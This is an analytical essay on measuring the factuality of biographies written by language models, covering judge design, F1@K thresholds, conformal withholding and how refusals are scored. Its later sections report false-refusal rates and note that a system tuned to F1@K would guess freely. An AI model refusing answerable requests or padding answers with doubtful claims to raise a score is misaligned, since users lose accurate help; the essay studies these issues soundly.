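*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) collects facts about 524 well-known computer scientists and measures how far generated biographies agree with those facts. A single copy of ChatGPT scored 66.0. When several copies read one another's biographies and revised their own, the score rose to 73.8.

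*Observations for doing debate with models behind APIs*, a 2024 replication, gives a scoring rule for this test. The judge answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to whether the biography is consistent with the fact. The score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the total number of "yes" and "no" answers, so it excludes facts marked "uncertain".

For example, biography A covers five of the scientist's 20 reference facts and contradicts none. Biography B covers ten. Suppose two of its false claims contradict facts on the list.

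| | Biography A | Biography B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered | 5 | 10 |
| Facts contradicted | 0 | 2 |
| Facts not mentioned | 15 | 8 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Consistency, omissions left out | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Consistency, omissions counted as consistent | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Under either consistency score A wins, although it covers half as many facts. Only if omissions count as inconsistent does the score equal recall.

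Du and colleagues observed that the debating copies of the model tended to drop facts they disagreed about. If the original test, like the replication, didn't penalize omissions, debate could have raised the score by removing false claims, without the biographies covering any more facts.

The replication also found that judges differed mainly in how often they answered "uncertain". One version of GPT-4 Turbo was the most lenient judge, usually answering "yes". Once the prompt included an instruction to answer "uncertain" if the fact neither refuted nor supported the biography, the same model gave that answer more often than any other judge.

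Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, used biographies of the same 524 scientists written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had Gemini judge each pair of biography and fact five times and took the majority verdict, "consistent" or "inconsistent". In their example, a biography of Richard Hamming says that he worked on the Manhattan Project and joined Bell Labs in 1945. Gemini judged this inconsistent with the reference fact, in which he joined in 1946 after working on the Manhattan Project. It accepted another fact, that Hamming was a mathematician who contributed to computer engineering and communications, although the biography excerpt in the example doesn't call him a mathematician.

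With only two labels, consistent and inconsistent, the judge has to give one of them to a fact the biography omits. Cowen-Breen and colleagues call their data balanced, which suggests that about half the pairs were inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro is unlikely to have contradicted half the known facts about famous computer scientists. Unless the pairs were chosen to be balanced, the judge probably labeled many omissions inconsistent, which would make the share of consistent pairs closer to recall. But this is a guess, and an evaluator shouldn't report that share as recall without knowing how the judge labels omissions.

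A safer question is whether the biography states or implies the fact, with three possible answers: covered, contradicted or not mentioned. Recall is then the share of facts covered, and the evaluator can also report the share contradicted.

### How finely to split the facts

The Hamming example also shows that a biography's score depends heavily on how many details each fact contains. The biography had the Manhattan Project and Bell Labs right, but it got no credit for the fact because one year was wrong. One of the larger facts in the same collection combines Aaron Sloman's birthplace, his parents' origins, his schooling in Cape Town, a degree in mathematics and physics, and a doctorate from Oxford. If a biography included two of these five details, a strict judge treating them as one fact would score it 0, and a lenient judge would score it 1. If the list counted the details separately,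 the score would be 2/5.

Splitting only some of the facts also changes their weight. Suppose a list has ten facts, one of which is that the scientist won a certain medal in 1962 for her work on enzymes. Another evaluator splits this into three facts: that she won the medal, that she won it in 1962, and that she won it for her work on enzymes. The list now has 12 facts. Three biographies would score as follows with a strict judge:

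| What the biography covers | Medal as one fact | Medal as three facts |
|---|---|---|
| Medal with year and reason, 4 other facts | 5/10 = 0.50 | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Medal only, 5 other facts | 5/10 = 0.50 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| No medal, 6 other facts | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/12 = 0.50 |

The biography without the medal comes first on one list and ties for last on the other. An evaluator can avoid this by splitting the fact for judging but giving each part a weight of one third, so that the medal still counts as one fact out of ten. The scores are then 0.50, 0.53 and 0.60. The second biography gets some credit for mentioning the medal, and splitting the fact into more parts no longer gives the medal more weight than the other facts.

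Dejl and colleagues found that the effect can be large. They scored answers to 500 Reddit questions with both the question method and the single request. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.71 with the question method and 0.83 with the single request. They think the scores differed because the questions covered more and smaller facts. The same models came first and last with both methods, so the rankings may be more reliable than the scores. Two recall figures are comparable only if the lists were split in the same way.

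### Testing the judge against people

Before relying on an automated judge, the evaluator should have people label a sample of facts and compare their labels with the judge's. At least two people should label the same facts independently, because their rate of agreement shows how closely the judge could be expected to match a person's labels.

Small facts with simple verdicts are probably easier to judge consistently than degrees of coverage. In *SparkMe* (2026), which measures how well automated interviews cover a set of topics, three people rated coverage from 1 to 5. All three gave the same rating for only 39% of the samples, though they were within one point of each other for 82%. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a test of memory in AI assistants, people judged individual criteria, and each pair of judges agreed on 93% to 95% of them. The tasks differ, so the rating scale may not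 be the only reason for the gap.

A judge's scores can correlate well with experts' scores and still be wrong on average. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) tested a judge of chess commentary on 25 positions, where the commentary was supposed to include certain key points. The judge's recall scores correlated at 0.73 and 0.75 with those of two experts, not far below the experts' correlation with each other, 0.84. But its average recall was 0.33, while the experts' averages were between 0.41 and 0.47. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because it stays the same if a judge subtracts 0.1 from every score.

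It also matters whether a judge is compared with one person or with the average of several people, because an average contains less random error than one person's ratings. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), pairs of people had correlations of 0.72 to 0.78 on 240 items, and the judge had a correlation of 0.71 with the average of three people. The judge had the easier comparison, so these figures don't show that it was nearly as good as a person.

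Ardestani and colleagues' error counts show how a judge can be right on average and still often wrong. They examined 50 difficult cases from each dataset. The figures are percentages of those cases, and the last column is the resulting change in measured recall, in percentage points:

| LongRecall with | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Effect on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, QAMPARI | 28 | 4 | +24 |
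| Gemini, ExpertQA | 28 | 10 | +18 |
| Qwen, QAMPARI | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Qwen, ExpertQA | 14 | 16 | −2 |

On ExpertQA, Qwen was wrong in 30% of the cases, but its errors nearly cancelled out. Its average over many difficult cases would therefore be fairly accurate, even though it would be unreliable for identifying which facts a particular biography is missing. Gemini was too lenient, often accepting a general statement where the fact gave a specific year. Error rates on ordinary cases should be lower.

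An evaluator can use the labelled sample to correct the average. Suppose people and the judge both label 200 facts chosen at random. The people find 100 of them covered. The judge misses 20 of these and wrongly accepts five others, so it counts 85 as covered. Its recall on the sample is 0.425, compared with 0.50 for the people, although the two agree on 87.5% of the facts. On 4,000 other facts from the same evaluation, the judge alone finds a recall of 0.40. Cowen-Breen and colleagues describe a standard correction, which adds the average difference on the labelled sample to the judge's average on the rest:

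Corrected recall = 0.40 + (0.50 − 0.425) = 0.475

The uncertainty comes mostly from the small sample. The differences between the human and automated verdicts have a variance of 0.119, and the judge's verdicts on the other facts have a variance of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The standard error is √(0.119/200 + 0.24/4,000), or about 0.026, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.475 ± 0.05. With the 200 human labels alone, it would be 0.50 ± 0.07. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat facts from the same biography as independent. Sampling whole biographies and calculating the variation between them avoids this problem.

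The correction requires a random sample, which isn't always the most informative kind. *From Recall to Forgetting* used several automated judges and chose 100 criteria to include both unanimous and split verdicts. Agreement with people was highest when the judges were unanimous. Labelling extra split cases helps show what goes wrong, but the evaluator then has to weight the results by how common split verdicts are among all facts. If the judges split on 10% of all facts and are wrong on 20% of those and 2% of the rest, the overall error rate is 3.8%. Without weighting, a sample with equal numbers of split and unanimous verdicts would give 11%.

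An evaluator comparing models should measure the judge's errors and correct recall separately for each model. A judge that misses paraphrases will underestimate recall more for a model that writes long, indirect sentences than for one that writes short, plain ones. The report should give the number of labelled facts, the agreement between the people who labelled them, the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts for each model, and recall before and after correction. If each model's recall is uncertain by 0.05, a difference of 0.03 between two models isn't enough to rank them.

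## Saying more against being right

When a model has low confidence in a fact about someone, it can include the fact anyway, leave it out, or write something vaguer. This choice comes up more often in longer biographies, because the model runs out of high-confidence facts.

### Why precision falls with length

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore set, changing only the requested length. They checked each claim against a Wikipedia page and, if the page didn't support it, against a Google search. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. For 140 subjects that aren't people, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

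The added claims are less accurate than these averages suggest. If a 500-word biography makes five times as many claims as a 100-word one, and a fifth of its claims are as accurate as those in the short biography, the remaining claims have a precision of (5 × 90.5 − 94.5)/4, or 89.5%. About one in ten of the added claims would then be wrong, compared with one in 18 claims in the short biography.

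Min and colleagues suggested that early mistakes lead to later ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues marked each claim as right or wrong and measured how well that predicted whether later claims were right. The correlation was about 0.1 for the next claim and close to zero beyond that. Neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, so even the 0.1 may only mean that some sentences cover harder facts.

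They also put an error into the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from there. For example, they moved Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The table gives precision in percent:

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.08 | 92.01 | 90.79 |
| Altered opening | 82.95 | 91.50 | 91.17 |

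The wrong birthday had almost no effect on the rest of the text, but little else in a biography depends on a birthday. An opening that called Ford a tennis player might have led to many more errors.

Another possible explanation is that a model becomes less accurate as the text it has already written gets longer. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 200 words about each person's career after a section on their early life. Precision in the career section was 92.50% when the earlier section had 100 words and 92.26% when it had about 400. When the earlier section covered personal life instead, precision rose slightly as that section got longer.

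They favour the explanation that the model runs out of reliable facts. To test it, they compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, pooling the answers so both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. For early life and career, precision was 86.02% with one topic per answer and 88.27% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.49% and 85.35%. The two-topic prompts differed only in the order of the topics, so GPT-4o probably repeated many facts. The experiment therefore mostly compares 200 words on a topic with 400, which is still a fair test of whether facts run out.

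One of their illustrations is less convincing. GPT-4o's 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru dated his term as chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court from February 2010. Its 200-word biography said he became chief justice in 2009, which the checker couldn't support. On this point, the longer text gave a different date for the same event rather than going deeper into his life.

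All these experiments used one August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the size of the effect may differ for other models. The effect is probably larger for little-known people, since a model runs out of facts about them sooner.

### When one more claim raises the score

If added claims are less reliable than earlier ones, a system needs a point at which to stop. F1@K implies one. For a biography with T claims, of which S are supported and S is below the target K, the score is 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim that has a probability p of being true raises T by 1 and S by p on average:

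Expected new score = 2(S + p) / (T + K + 1)

This is higher than the old score if (S + p)(T + K) is greater than S(T + K + 1). Multiplying out and cancelling leaves p(T + K) > S, so the claim raises the expected score if:

p > S / (T + K) = F1@K / 2

Biography A has five supported claims out of five. With K = 32, adding a claim raises its expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is above 5/37, or 13.5%. Biography B has 24 supported claims out of 30, so its threshold is 24/62, or 38.7%. The threshold is half of F1@K, which stays below 1 until the biography has K supported claims. Until then, the threshold is below 50%, so any claim that is more likely true than false raises the expected score.

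Once S reaches K, the score is 2S/(T + S), and a different threshold applies. Writing N for T + S, a true claim raises the score by 2(T − S)/(N(N + 2)), and a false one lowers it by 2S/(N(N + 1)). N + 1 and N + 2 are nearly equal, so the claim raises the expected score if p(T − S) is greater than about (1 − p)S. This simplifies to:

p > S / T, approximately

The threshold is now roughly the biography's current precision. If 40 of 50 claims are supported, the precision is 80% and the exact threshold is 80.2%.

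The change at K is abrupt. When a biography has 31 supported claims out of 39, adding another raises its expected score if that claim is more than 44% likely to be true. At 32 out of 40, the next claim must be more than 80% likely to be true. A system tuned to this score would guess freely until it had 32 supported claims and then become cautious, regardless of who the biography is about or who is reading it.

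About 89.5% of the claims added in GPT-4o's longer biographies were true. Adding them would raise F1@K for any biography below the target, but would lower it for a biography already past the target, because the precision of the existing text was above 90%.

### Guesses about real people

Suppose the system that wrote A could add 20 more claims, each with a 30% chance of being true. On average, the new biography would contain 11 true claims and 14 false ones. The expected F1@32 would rise from 0.27 to 0.39.

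Few readers would prefer this version. They can't tell which 14 claims are false, so they can no longer rely on the five that were solid. The scientist herself, if she is alive, might object even more. A false statement that she fabricated data could lose her a job, but F1@K counts it as one unsupported claim, the same as a wrong graduation year.

A threshold of p implies that a false claim does p/(1 − p) times as much harm as a true claim does good. This ratio is 0.16 for A and 0.63 for B. Someone who thinks that one false claim about a real person outweighs nine true ones would require each claim to be at least 90% likely to be true.

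An evaluator can move the threshold by weighting precision more heavily. In the version of F with a β, which TREC set above 1 to favour recall, a β below 1 favours precision. Substituting Recall@K for recall, below the target the score and the threshold become:

Fβ@K = (1 + β²)S / (T + β²K)

p > S / (T + β²K)

With K = 32, the thresholds are:

| β | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Upper limit below the target |
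|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5% | 38.7% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 38.5% | 63.2% | 80% |
| 1/3 | 58.4% | 71.5% | 90% |

Past the target, recall stays at 1 and the threshold is again about the current precision, whatever the value of β.

Even with a low β, the threshold depends on what the biography already contains. With β = 1/2, a text with only five supported claims out of 30 gains from any added claim that has more than a 5/38 (13%) chance of being true. Guesses that would lower a good biography's score can therefore raise a bad one's.

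A simpler score avoids this by counting the true claims and subtracting a fixed penalty c for each false one. The threshold is then c/(1 + c) for every biography, for example 80% if c = 4. A scores 5 and B scores 24 − 6c, so A scores higher if one false claim cancels more than about 3.2 true ones. The disagreement between someone who prefers A and someone who prefers B is easier to see in c than in β. But the score has no upper limit, so true trivia can raise it indefinitely unless the evaluator caps the count or weights the facts by importance.

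### Withholding doubtful claims

A system can also write a full draft, score its confidence in each claim, and delete the claims that score lowest. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) compared three ways to produce these scores. The first is to have the model write the biography several more times and count how many versions contain the claim. The second is to ask the model whether the claim is true and use the probability it gives to "true" rather than "false". The third is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

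The system ranks the claims by confidence and drops those below a threshold. Suppose it does this for biography B, and the ranking is good but imperfect:

| Claims kept | True claims kept | Precision | F1@32 | Fβ@32 with β = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 21 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

F1@32 is highest when all 25 claims are included, because three of the five least certain claims are true, and 60% is above the threshold. With β = 1/2, the score is highest when those five are withheld (0.804 at 20 claims, compared with 0.795 at 25).

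Plotting precision against the number of true claims kept gives a curve, which shows more than a single score does. If one system's curve is above another's everywhere, that system has higher precision at every level of content, and evaluators don't need to agree on β. If the curves cross, the better system depends on how much content the evaluator wants. With a reference list, recall can replace the number of true claims on the horizontal axis. Deleting claims at random is a useful baseline, which on average leaves B's precision at 0.80 regardless of how many claims are deleted.

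How far a curve rises above this baseline depends on whether true claims get higher confidence than false ones. This differs from calibration, which means that claims with 70% confidence are true 70% of the time. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on short true and false statements in eight languages. Its confidence score compares the probability a model assigns to a statement after an introduction calling it true with the probability after one calling it false. The score was better calibrated in Hindi than in English, with an average error of 0.06 against 0.16. But true statements outscored false ones only 58% of the time in Hindi, compared with 78% in English (chance is 50%). Withholding low-scoring claims would therefore work much better in English, despite the worse calibration.

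A rule such as "add the claim if p exceeds 38.7%" needs calibrated probabilities. In Liu and Wu's test with Llama 2 7B, the confidence scores based on repeated writing typically differed from the true rate by about 57 percentage points (the square root of the average squared error they report). A simple correction fitted to labelled claims reduced the error to 1.5 points overall, but it was still about 24 points in the worst of 77 subgroups of people. Including the subgroups in the correction reduced the worst subgroup's error to about eight points. The models are old, but the same check is worth making for any new one.

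Withholding claims can also damage a biography in ways that precision doesn't measure. The facts a model is surest of are often nationality and profession, so a strict threshold can reduce a biography to what the reader already knew. If a system is 95% sure that a former mayor faced a fraud charge and 80% sure that she was acquitted, a 90% threshold keeps the charge and deletes the acquittal. Claims that qualify each other should be kept or removed together.

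### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose the threshold from labelled examples so that a stated share of biographies will contain no false claims. The version that Liu and Wu tested, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed, works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. Take 99 biographies in which someone has labelled every claim as true or false.
2. For each biography, note the highest confidence score of any false claim, or zero if there are none.
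3. Sort the 99 numbers and use the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. In each new biography, delete every claim that scores at or below the cutoff.

If the new person comes from the same population as the other 99, that person's number is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. So there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the cutoff, in which case the deletions remove every false claim. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the system then has to delete more.

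Requiring every claim in a biography to be true is a strict target. If a biography has 30 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 55%. For that chance to reach 90%, each claim would need about a 99.6% chance of being true.

The guarantee also doesn't cover completeness. An empty biography has no false claims, so a system could meet any target by deleting everything. The guarantee doesn't limit how many errors the other 10% of biographies contain, either.

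A cutoff that meets its target on average over everyone can still miss it for particular kinds of people. Liu and Wu tested this on 8,541 people whose names they found through questions put to Google. Over the whole set, the share of error-free biographies was almost exactly on target. Within subgroups based on attributes such as sex, it missed the target by as much as 10 percentage points on average in some tests. Using subgroup information when setting the cutoffs reduced these errors, though by less than it had improved calibration. An evaluator who sets a cutoff using biographies of celebrities therefore can't assume that it will meet the target for local politicians.

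Deleting sentences can also leave disjointed text. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) instead chose among complete drafts. They had Llama 3.3 70B write 20 biographies of each of 682 people from the FActScore data. GPT-4o rated each claim from 0 to 1, assuming the earlier claims were true, and a draft's score was the product of these ratings. They drew the answer from the drafts whose scores reached a threshold and a refusal saying that the system didn't know the person. The refusal had a starting weight of 10%.

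If m of the 20 drafts pass, the chance of drawing the refusal is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9m/20)

This is 10% if all the drafts pass, 53% if two do and 100% if none do. The procedure picks the threshold from labelled drafts about other people, to keep the average chance of returning a biography with any false claim below the chosen limit. Because a draft's score is a product, each added claim rated below 1 lowers it, which favours shorter drafts.

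Emmenegger and colleagues' method, which chooses among drafts, and the deletion method both met their targets in 10 random splits of the data, each with 50 people for testing and the rest for setting the threshold. Deletion removed claims from everyone's biography, while choosing among drafts produced full biographies for some people and refusals for others. At strict targets, the biographies that Emmenegger and colleagues' method did return had substantially more claims, and GPT-5.4 rated them as more complete and helpful. But when the average included refusals, the deletion method was rated higher, apparently because GPT-5.4 rated a thin biography above a refusal.

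Among the biographies the new method returned, the share without any false claim was slightly lower than with deletion. This is compatible with the guarantee, which counts a refusal as factual. If a system with a 90% target refuses 60% of the time, the 10% of responses allowed to contain errors can all fall within the other 40%, so up to a quarter of the biographies people read could contain a false claim.

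The guarantee also depends on the labels. GPT-5.4 labelled the claims using each person's Wikipedia article, so "no false claim" means no claim that GPT-5.4 would mark as false after reading that article. A report on any such method should give the number of true claims per person, counting refusals as zero, the same number for written biographies only, and the share of written biographies that contain an error.

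### Higher precision from saying less

Srey and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, to transfer its better judgement of facts in English to Hindi. They tried two training objectives on Hindi statements paired with English translations. "Full" pulled the model's likelihood for each Hindi statement towards the English value, both when introductory text called the statement true and when it called it false. "CFE" matched only the difference between the two likelihoods. They trained a separate version for each of six topics, then had the models write Hindi biographies of 50 people from the FActScore set. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the biographies.

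The last column is a rough F1@32 calculated from the averages:

| Model | Precision (%) | Claims per person | Correct claims per person | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.47 | 11.72 | 3.22 | 0.15 |
| Full, cities | 33.73 | 3.38 | 1.14 | 0.06 |
| Full, companies | 33.55 | 12.16 | 4.08 | 0.18 |
| Full, average of six topics | 32.42 | 8.29 | 2.69 | – |
| CFE, average of six topics | 32.88 | 10.92 | 3.59 | – |

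Training on statements about cities gave almost the same precision as training on statements about companies. But the model made more correct claims than before when trained on companies, and nearly two thirds fewer when trained on cities, which left about one correct claim per biography.

The model trained on cities also wasn't much better than chance at choosing which claims to leave out. Before training, 27.5% of its claims were correct. Deleting those claims at random until an average of 3.38 per person remained would have left 0.93 correct ones. The trained model made 1.14, a difference of about ten correct claims over 50 people.

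Even the gain in precision is uncertain. The 50 shorter biographies contained only about 169 claims. If the claims are independent, the 6.3-point rise has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance alone could plausibly produce it. The judge is another source of error, since it agreed with human labels on 83% of a sample of 71 Hindi claims. The fall from 11.72 claims to 3.38 is much too large to be due to chance.

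The averages over all six topics show a milder version of the same problem. Full lowered the number of correct claims and CFE raised it, but the two objectives had nearly equal precision, so an evaluator who reported only precision would have rated them about the same.

### Vaguer claims

A system that doesn't know the former mayor's exact date of birth can say that she was born in 1954, or in the 1950s, instead of guessing or leaving the date out. Precision is easy to measure for such claims, because a vague claim counts as supported if the source entails it.

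F1@K, however, counts a vague claim as much as an exact one. Replacing every doubtful detail with a safe generality can raise both precision and Recall@K. GPT-4o's short biography of Kakru credits him with "significant contributions to the legal field in India", which is hard to refute and tells the reader almost nothing. Evaluators can limit the effect of vague claims by having the splitter drop any that would be true of nearly anyone in the same profession.

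An all-or-nothing check against a reference list has the opposite problem. If the list gives the full date of birth, "born in 1954" earns no credit, which encourages the system to guess the day. As with the scientist's medal, the evaluator can divide the fact's weight among levels of detail, for example 0.4 for the decade, 0.4 for the year and 0.2 for the day.

Suppose the system is 99% sure of the decade, 85% sure of the year and 60% sure of the full date. A biography that gives the wrong day in the right year still entails the year, so it earns 0.8. The expected credit for each wording is:

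| Wording | Chance of being true | Expected recall credit | Credit minus 1 per false claim | Credit minus 3 per false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "born in the 1950s" | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| "born in 1954" | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| "born on 3 March 1954" | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.46 | −0.34 |

The full date still scores best on recall alone, since a more specific guess can only add credit. If the penalty for a false claim equals the credit for one whole fact, the year is the best choice, and if the penalty is three times that, the decade is. Partial credit therefore needs to be paired with a penalty for errors, or the system will always state the most specific claim it can.

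The levels should reflect how useful each version would be to a reader. "A major prize" is of little use if the list has "Nobel Prize", while "in the early 1990s" may be nearly as useful as "1992". The evaluator should set the levels beforehand and have the judge accept only those.

Hedged claims such as "she was probably born in 1954" also need a scoring rule. If the splitter removes "probably", the system gets the full penalty for a wrong date even though it expressed doubt. If the checker instead accepts any hedged claim as true, a system can avoid all penalties by adding "probably" to every sentence. One workable rule is to keep the hedge in the claim, then give partial recall credit if the fact is right and a partial penalty if it is wrong.

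However, vaguer wording can be worse for the person described. "She had legal troubles after leaving office" is true of the mayor, but it leaves a worse impression of her than the more specific "a court acquitted her of fraud in 2018". If a system has low confidence in the year, it should omit the year and keep the acquittal.

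## Scoring a refusal to write the biography

A model can refuse to write the biography, for example by replying that it has no information about the person. Such a reply contains no claims, so T and S are both zero and precision is 0/0, which is undefined. The reply also covers none of the reference facts and supplies none of the K target claims, so factual recall, Recall@K and F1@K are all zero.

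To average scores over many people, the evaluator has to decide how to count refusals. One convention leaves them out and averages over the biographies the model wrote. Another gives each refusal a score of zero. The evaluator can also report the refusal rate beside either average, or give credit for refusing when the model knows too little about the person. The first two conventions are related by a simple formula:

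Average with refusals at zero = average over written biographies × response rate

The response rate is the share of prompts for which the model wrote a biography.

### Two models compared

Suppose a test covers 100 people, 50 of them well known and 50 obscure. Every biography has 30 claims, and K is 32. Model A writes about everyone, with 27 true claims for each well-known person and nine for each obscure one. Model B does just as well on the well-known people and refuses to write about the others. (These models have nothing to do with biographies A and B of the scientist.)

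A biography of a well-known person has an F1@32 of 54/62, or 0.87, and A's biographies of obscure people have 18/62, or 0.29.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies written | 100 | 50 |
| Mean precision, refusals left out | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Mean precision, refusals at zero | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Mean F1@32, refusals left out | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Mean F1@32, refusals at zero | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| True claims | 1,800 | 1,350 |
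| False claims | 1,200 | 150 |

B wins easily if the evaluator leaves out refusals, and A wins if refusals count as zero. Comparing the models only on people they both wrote about gives a tie. That is fair as a measure of accuracy, but it ignores the 50 people only one model wrote about. If the evaluator compares many models, the people they all wrote about might also be mostly celebrities.

If refusals score zero, A beats B because of 50 biographies in which 70% of the claims are false, even though most readers would probably prefer no biography to one of those.

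The score that subtracts a penalty c for each false claim takes this into account. A scores 1,800 − 1,200c and B scores 1,350 − 150c, so B is ahead if 1,050c is greater than 450, which means:

c > 3/7, or about 0.43

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good (c = 1), B scores 1,200 and A scores 600. Above c = 1.5, A's score is negative, so A would score higher by refusing to write any biographies.

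A single biography of an obscure person gives the same limit. It adds 9 − 21c to A's score, which is positive only when the penalty c is below 3/7. At c = 3/7, the threshold c/(1 + c) is 0.30, which is A's precision for obscure people. A biography of any length raises the score only if its precision is above the threshold.

Giving credit for refusals can produce the same result without a penalty. If each refusal earns a credit t in the average precision, B scores 0.45 + 0.50t, which is more than A's 0.60 if t is above 0.30. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes such a rule, which Kalai and colleagues proposed for short questions. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. Subtracting t from all three and dividing by 1 − t turns them into 1, −t/(1 − t) and 0, so a credit of 0.30 is equivalent to a penalty of 3/7 for a wrong answer.

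The credit for refusing to write a biography should depend on whom it is about. If every refusal earned t = 0.70, a model that refused all 100 biographies would score 0.70 and beat A. If only refusals about the obscure people earned credit, it would score 0.35.

### Response rates in published biography tests

Min and colleagues left refusals out of FActScore but published the response rates. Their breakdown of the labels also gives the average precision with refusals at zero. All figures are in percent:

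| System | Response rate | FActScore | With refusals at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
| ChatGPT | 85.8 | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7 | 71.5 | 64.9 |

The ranking stays the same, but ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT falls from 15.8 points to 7.7. Min and colleagues presume that refusing improved the precision of ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. They think InstructGPT rarely refused because it wasn't trained to.

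An automated test of 12 models covered 500 other people. StableLM 7B refused a third of the prompts, more than any other model, yet only about 17% of the claims in the biographies it did write were supported. A model can therefore refuse often and still answer prompts it should have refused.

Average precision is a poor measure of completeness even when refusals score zero, as two other models from that test show. Vicuna 7B and Alpaca 7B both had FActScores of around 40%, but Vicuna refused 9% of the prompts and Alpaca refused none. Scoring refusals as zero would therefore put Alpaca ahead by about 40% to 36%. But Vicuna's biographies averaged 45.6 claims and Alpaca's averaged 17.4, so even counting its refusals, Vicuna supplied roughly 17 supported claims per person, compared with about seven for Alpaca.

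Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LUQ*, a study of how to estimate uncertainty in long texts, use the name "penalized factuality score" for the average with refusals at zero. On biographies from the FActScore data, GPT-4 scored 80.8 without the penalty and 72.4 with it. GPT-3.5 answered every prompt and scored 68.3 either way, so GPT-4's lead shrank from 12.5 points to 4.1. (Even this may be too large. The reported response rate for GPT-4 is 86.6%, which would give a penalised score of 70.0.)

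Response rates are hard to compare between studies. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, refused 16% of the prompts in Min and colleagues' automated test, while Zhang and colleagues report no refusals by GPT-3.5. The two studies may have used different versions of the model or different ways of recognising a refusal.

### False refusals in HalluLens

HalluLens reports a false refusal rate for LongWiki. Bang and colleagues assume that models learned from Wikipedia in training, so they count a refusal as false whenever a model claims ignorance about a prompt based on a Wikipedia article. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the rate fell with size, from 22.67% for the 8B version to 13.47% for 70B and 8.93% for 405B. GPT-4o refused 0.13% of the prompts.

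These rates would probably be much higher if LongWiki included obscure subjects. Bang and colleagues left them out because it is hard to measure how often a model makes false claims if it refuses most prompts. Their test of short factual questions does include obscure subjects, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of those questions. The difference comes partly from the type of question, since a model that can write a paragraph about an album may not know who played the flute on it.

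It is unclear whether refused prompts count in LongWiki's averages for precision, recall and F1. The caption of the results table describes the figures as averages over all prompts, but according to the text, LongWiki checks claims only in answers that aren't refusals.

The results suggest that the averages leave refusals out. If refusals counted as zero, Llama 3.1 8B's Recall@32 of 63.97%, divided by its response rate of 77.33%, would mean an average of 82.7% for the answers it did write. The 405B version, which is 50 times larger, would have 81.7%. The smaller model could have scored higher by refusing the prompts it would have answered worst, but this seems unlikely. The released code should show how refusals were counted.

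How refusals are scored can change the ranking of models. Llama 3.1 405B has a higher published F1@32 than Llama 3.3 70B (61.98 to 60.02), but it refused 9% of the prompts, while the 70B model refused less than 1%. If the published averages exclude refusals, scoring them as zero would put the 405B model behind, 56.4 to 59.6.

*Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) uses HalluLens to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which revise a whole text in steps instead of writing it word by word. It reports refusal rates of 18% to 29% for the short questions but gives no rate for LongWiki, so readers can't convert its LongWiki scores from one convention to the other. The main comparison also leaves out models trained to follow instructions, partly because refusal rates varied so much among the diffusion models of that kind.

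The short questions are a real example of the choice between A and B. Llama 3.1 405B answered 31.6% of them correctly and about 11.6% wrongly, and refused the rest. GPT-4o answered 52.6% correctly and 43.3% wrongly. The Llama model scores higher than GPT-4o if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.66.

### When a refusal is correct

Llama 3.1 8B may have been trained on text about an athlete who competed at one Olympic Games and retained almost nothing about her. If it refuses to write her biography, it seems too strict to count this as a false refusal because she has a Wikipedia article. The assumption that a model can write about anyone in its training data is reasonable for heads of state but doubtful for obscure people.

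A more direct test is to tell the model to write the biography anyway and check the result. The refusal was false if the forced biography reaches the precision the evaluator requires. If B's forced biographies of the obscure people each had a precision of 0.30, its refusals would all be correct for an evaluator who requires 0.70 and all false for one who requires 0.25. The test is imperfect because the model may refuse again or guess more freely than it would without the instruction.

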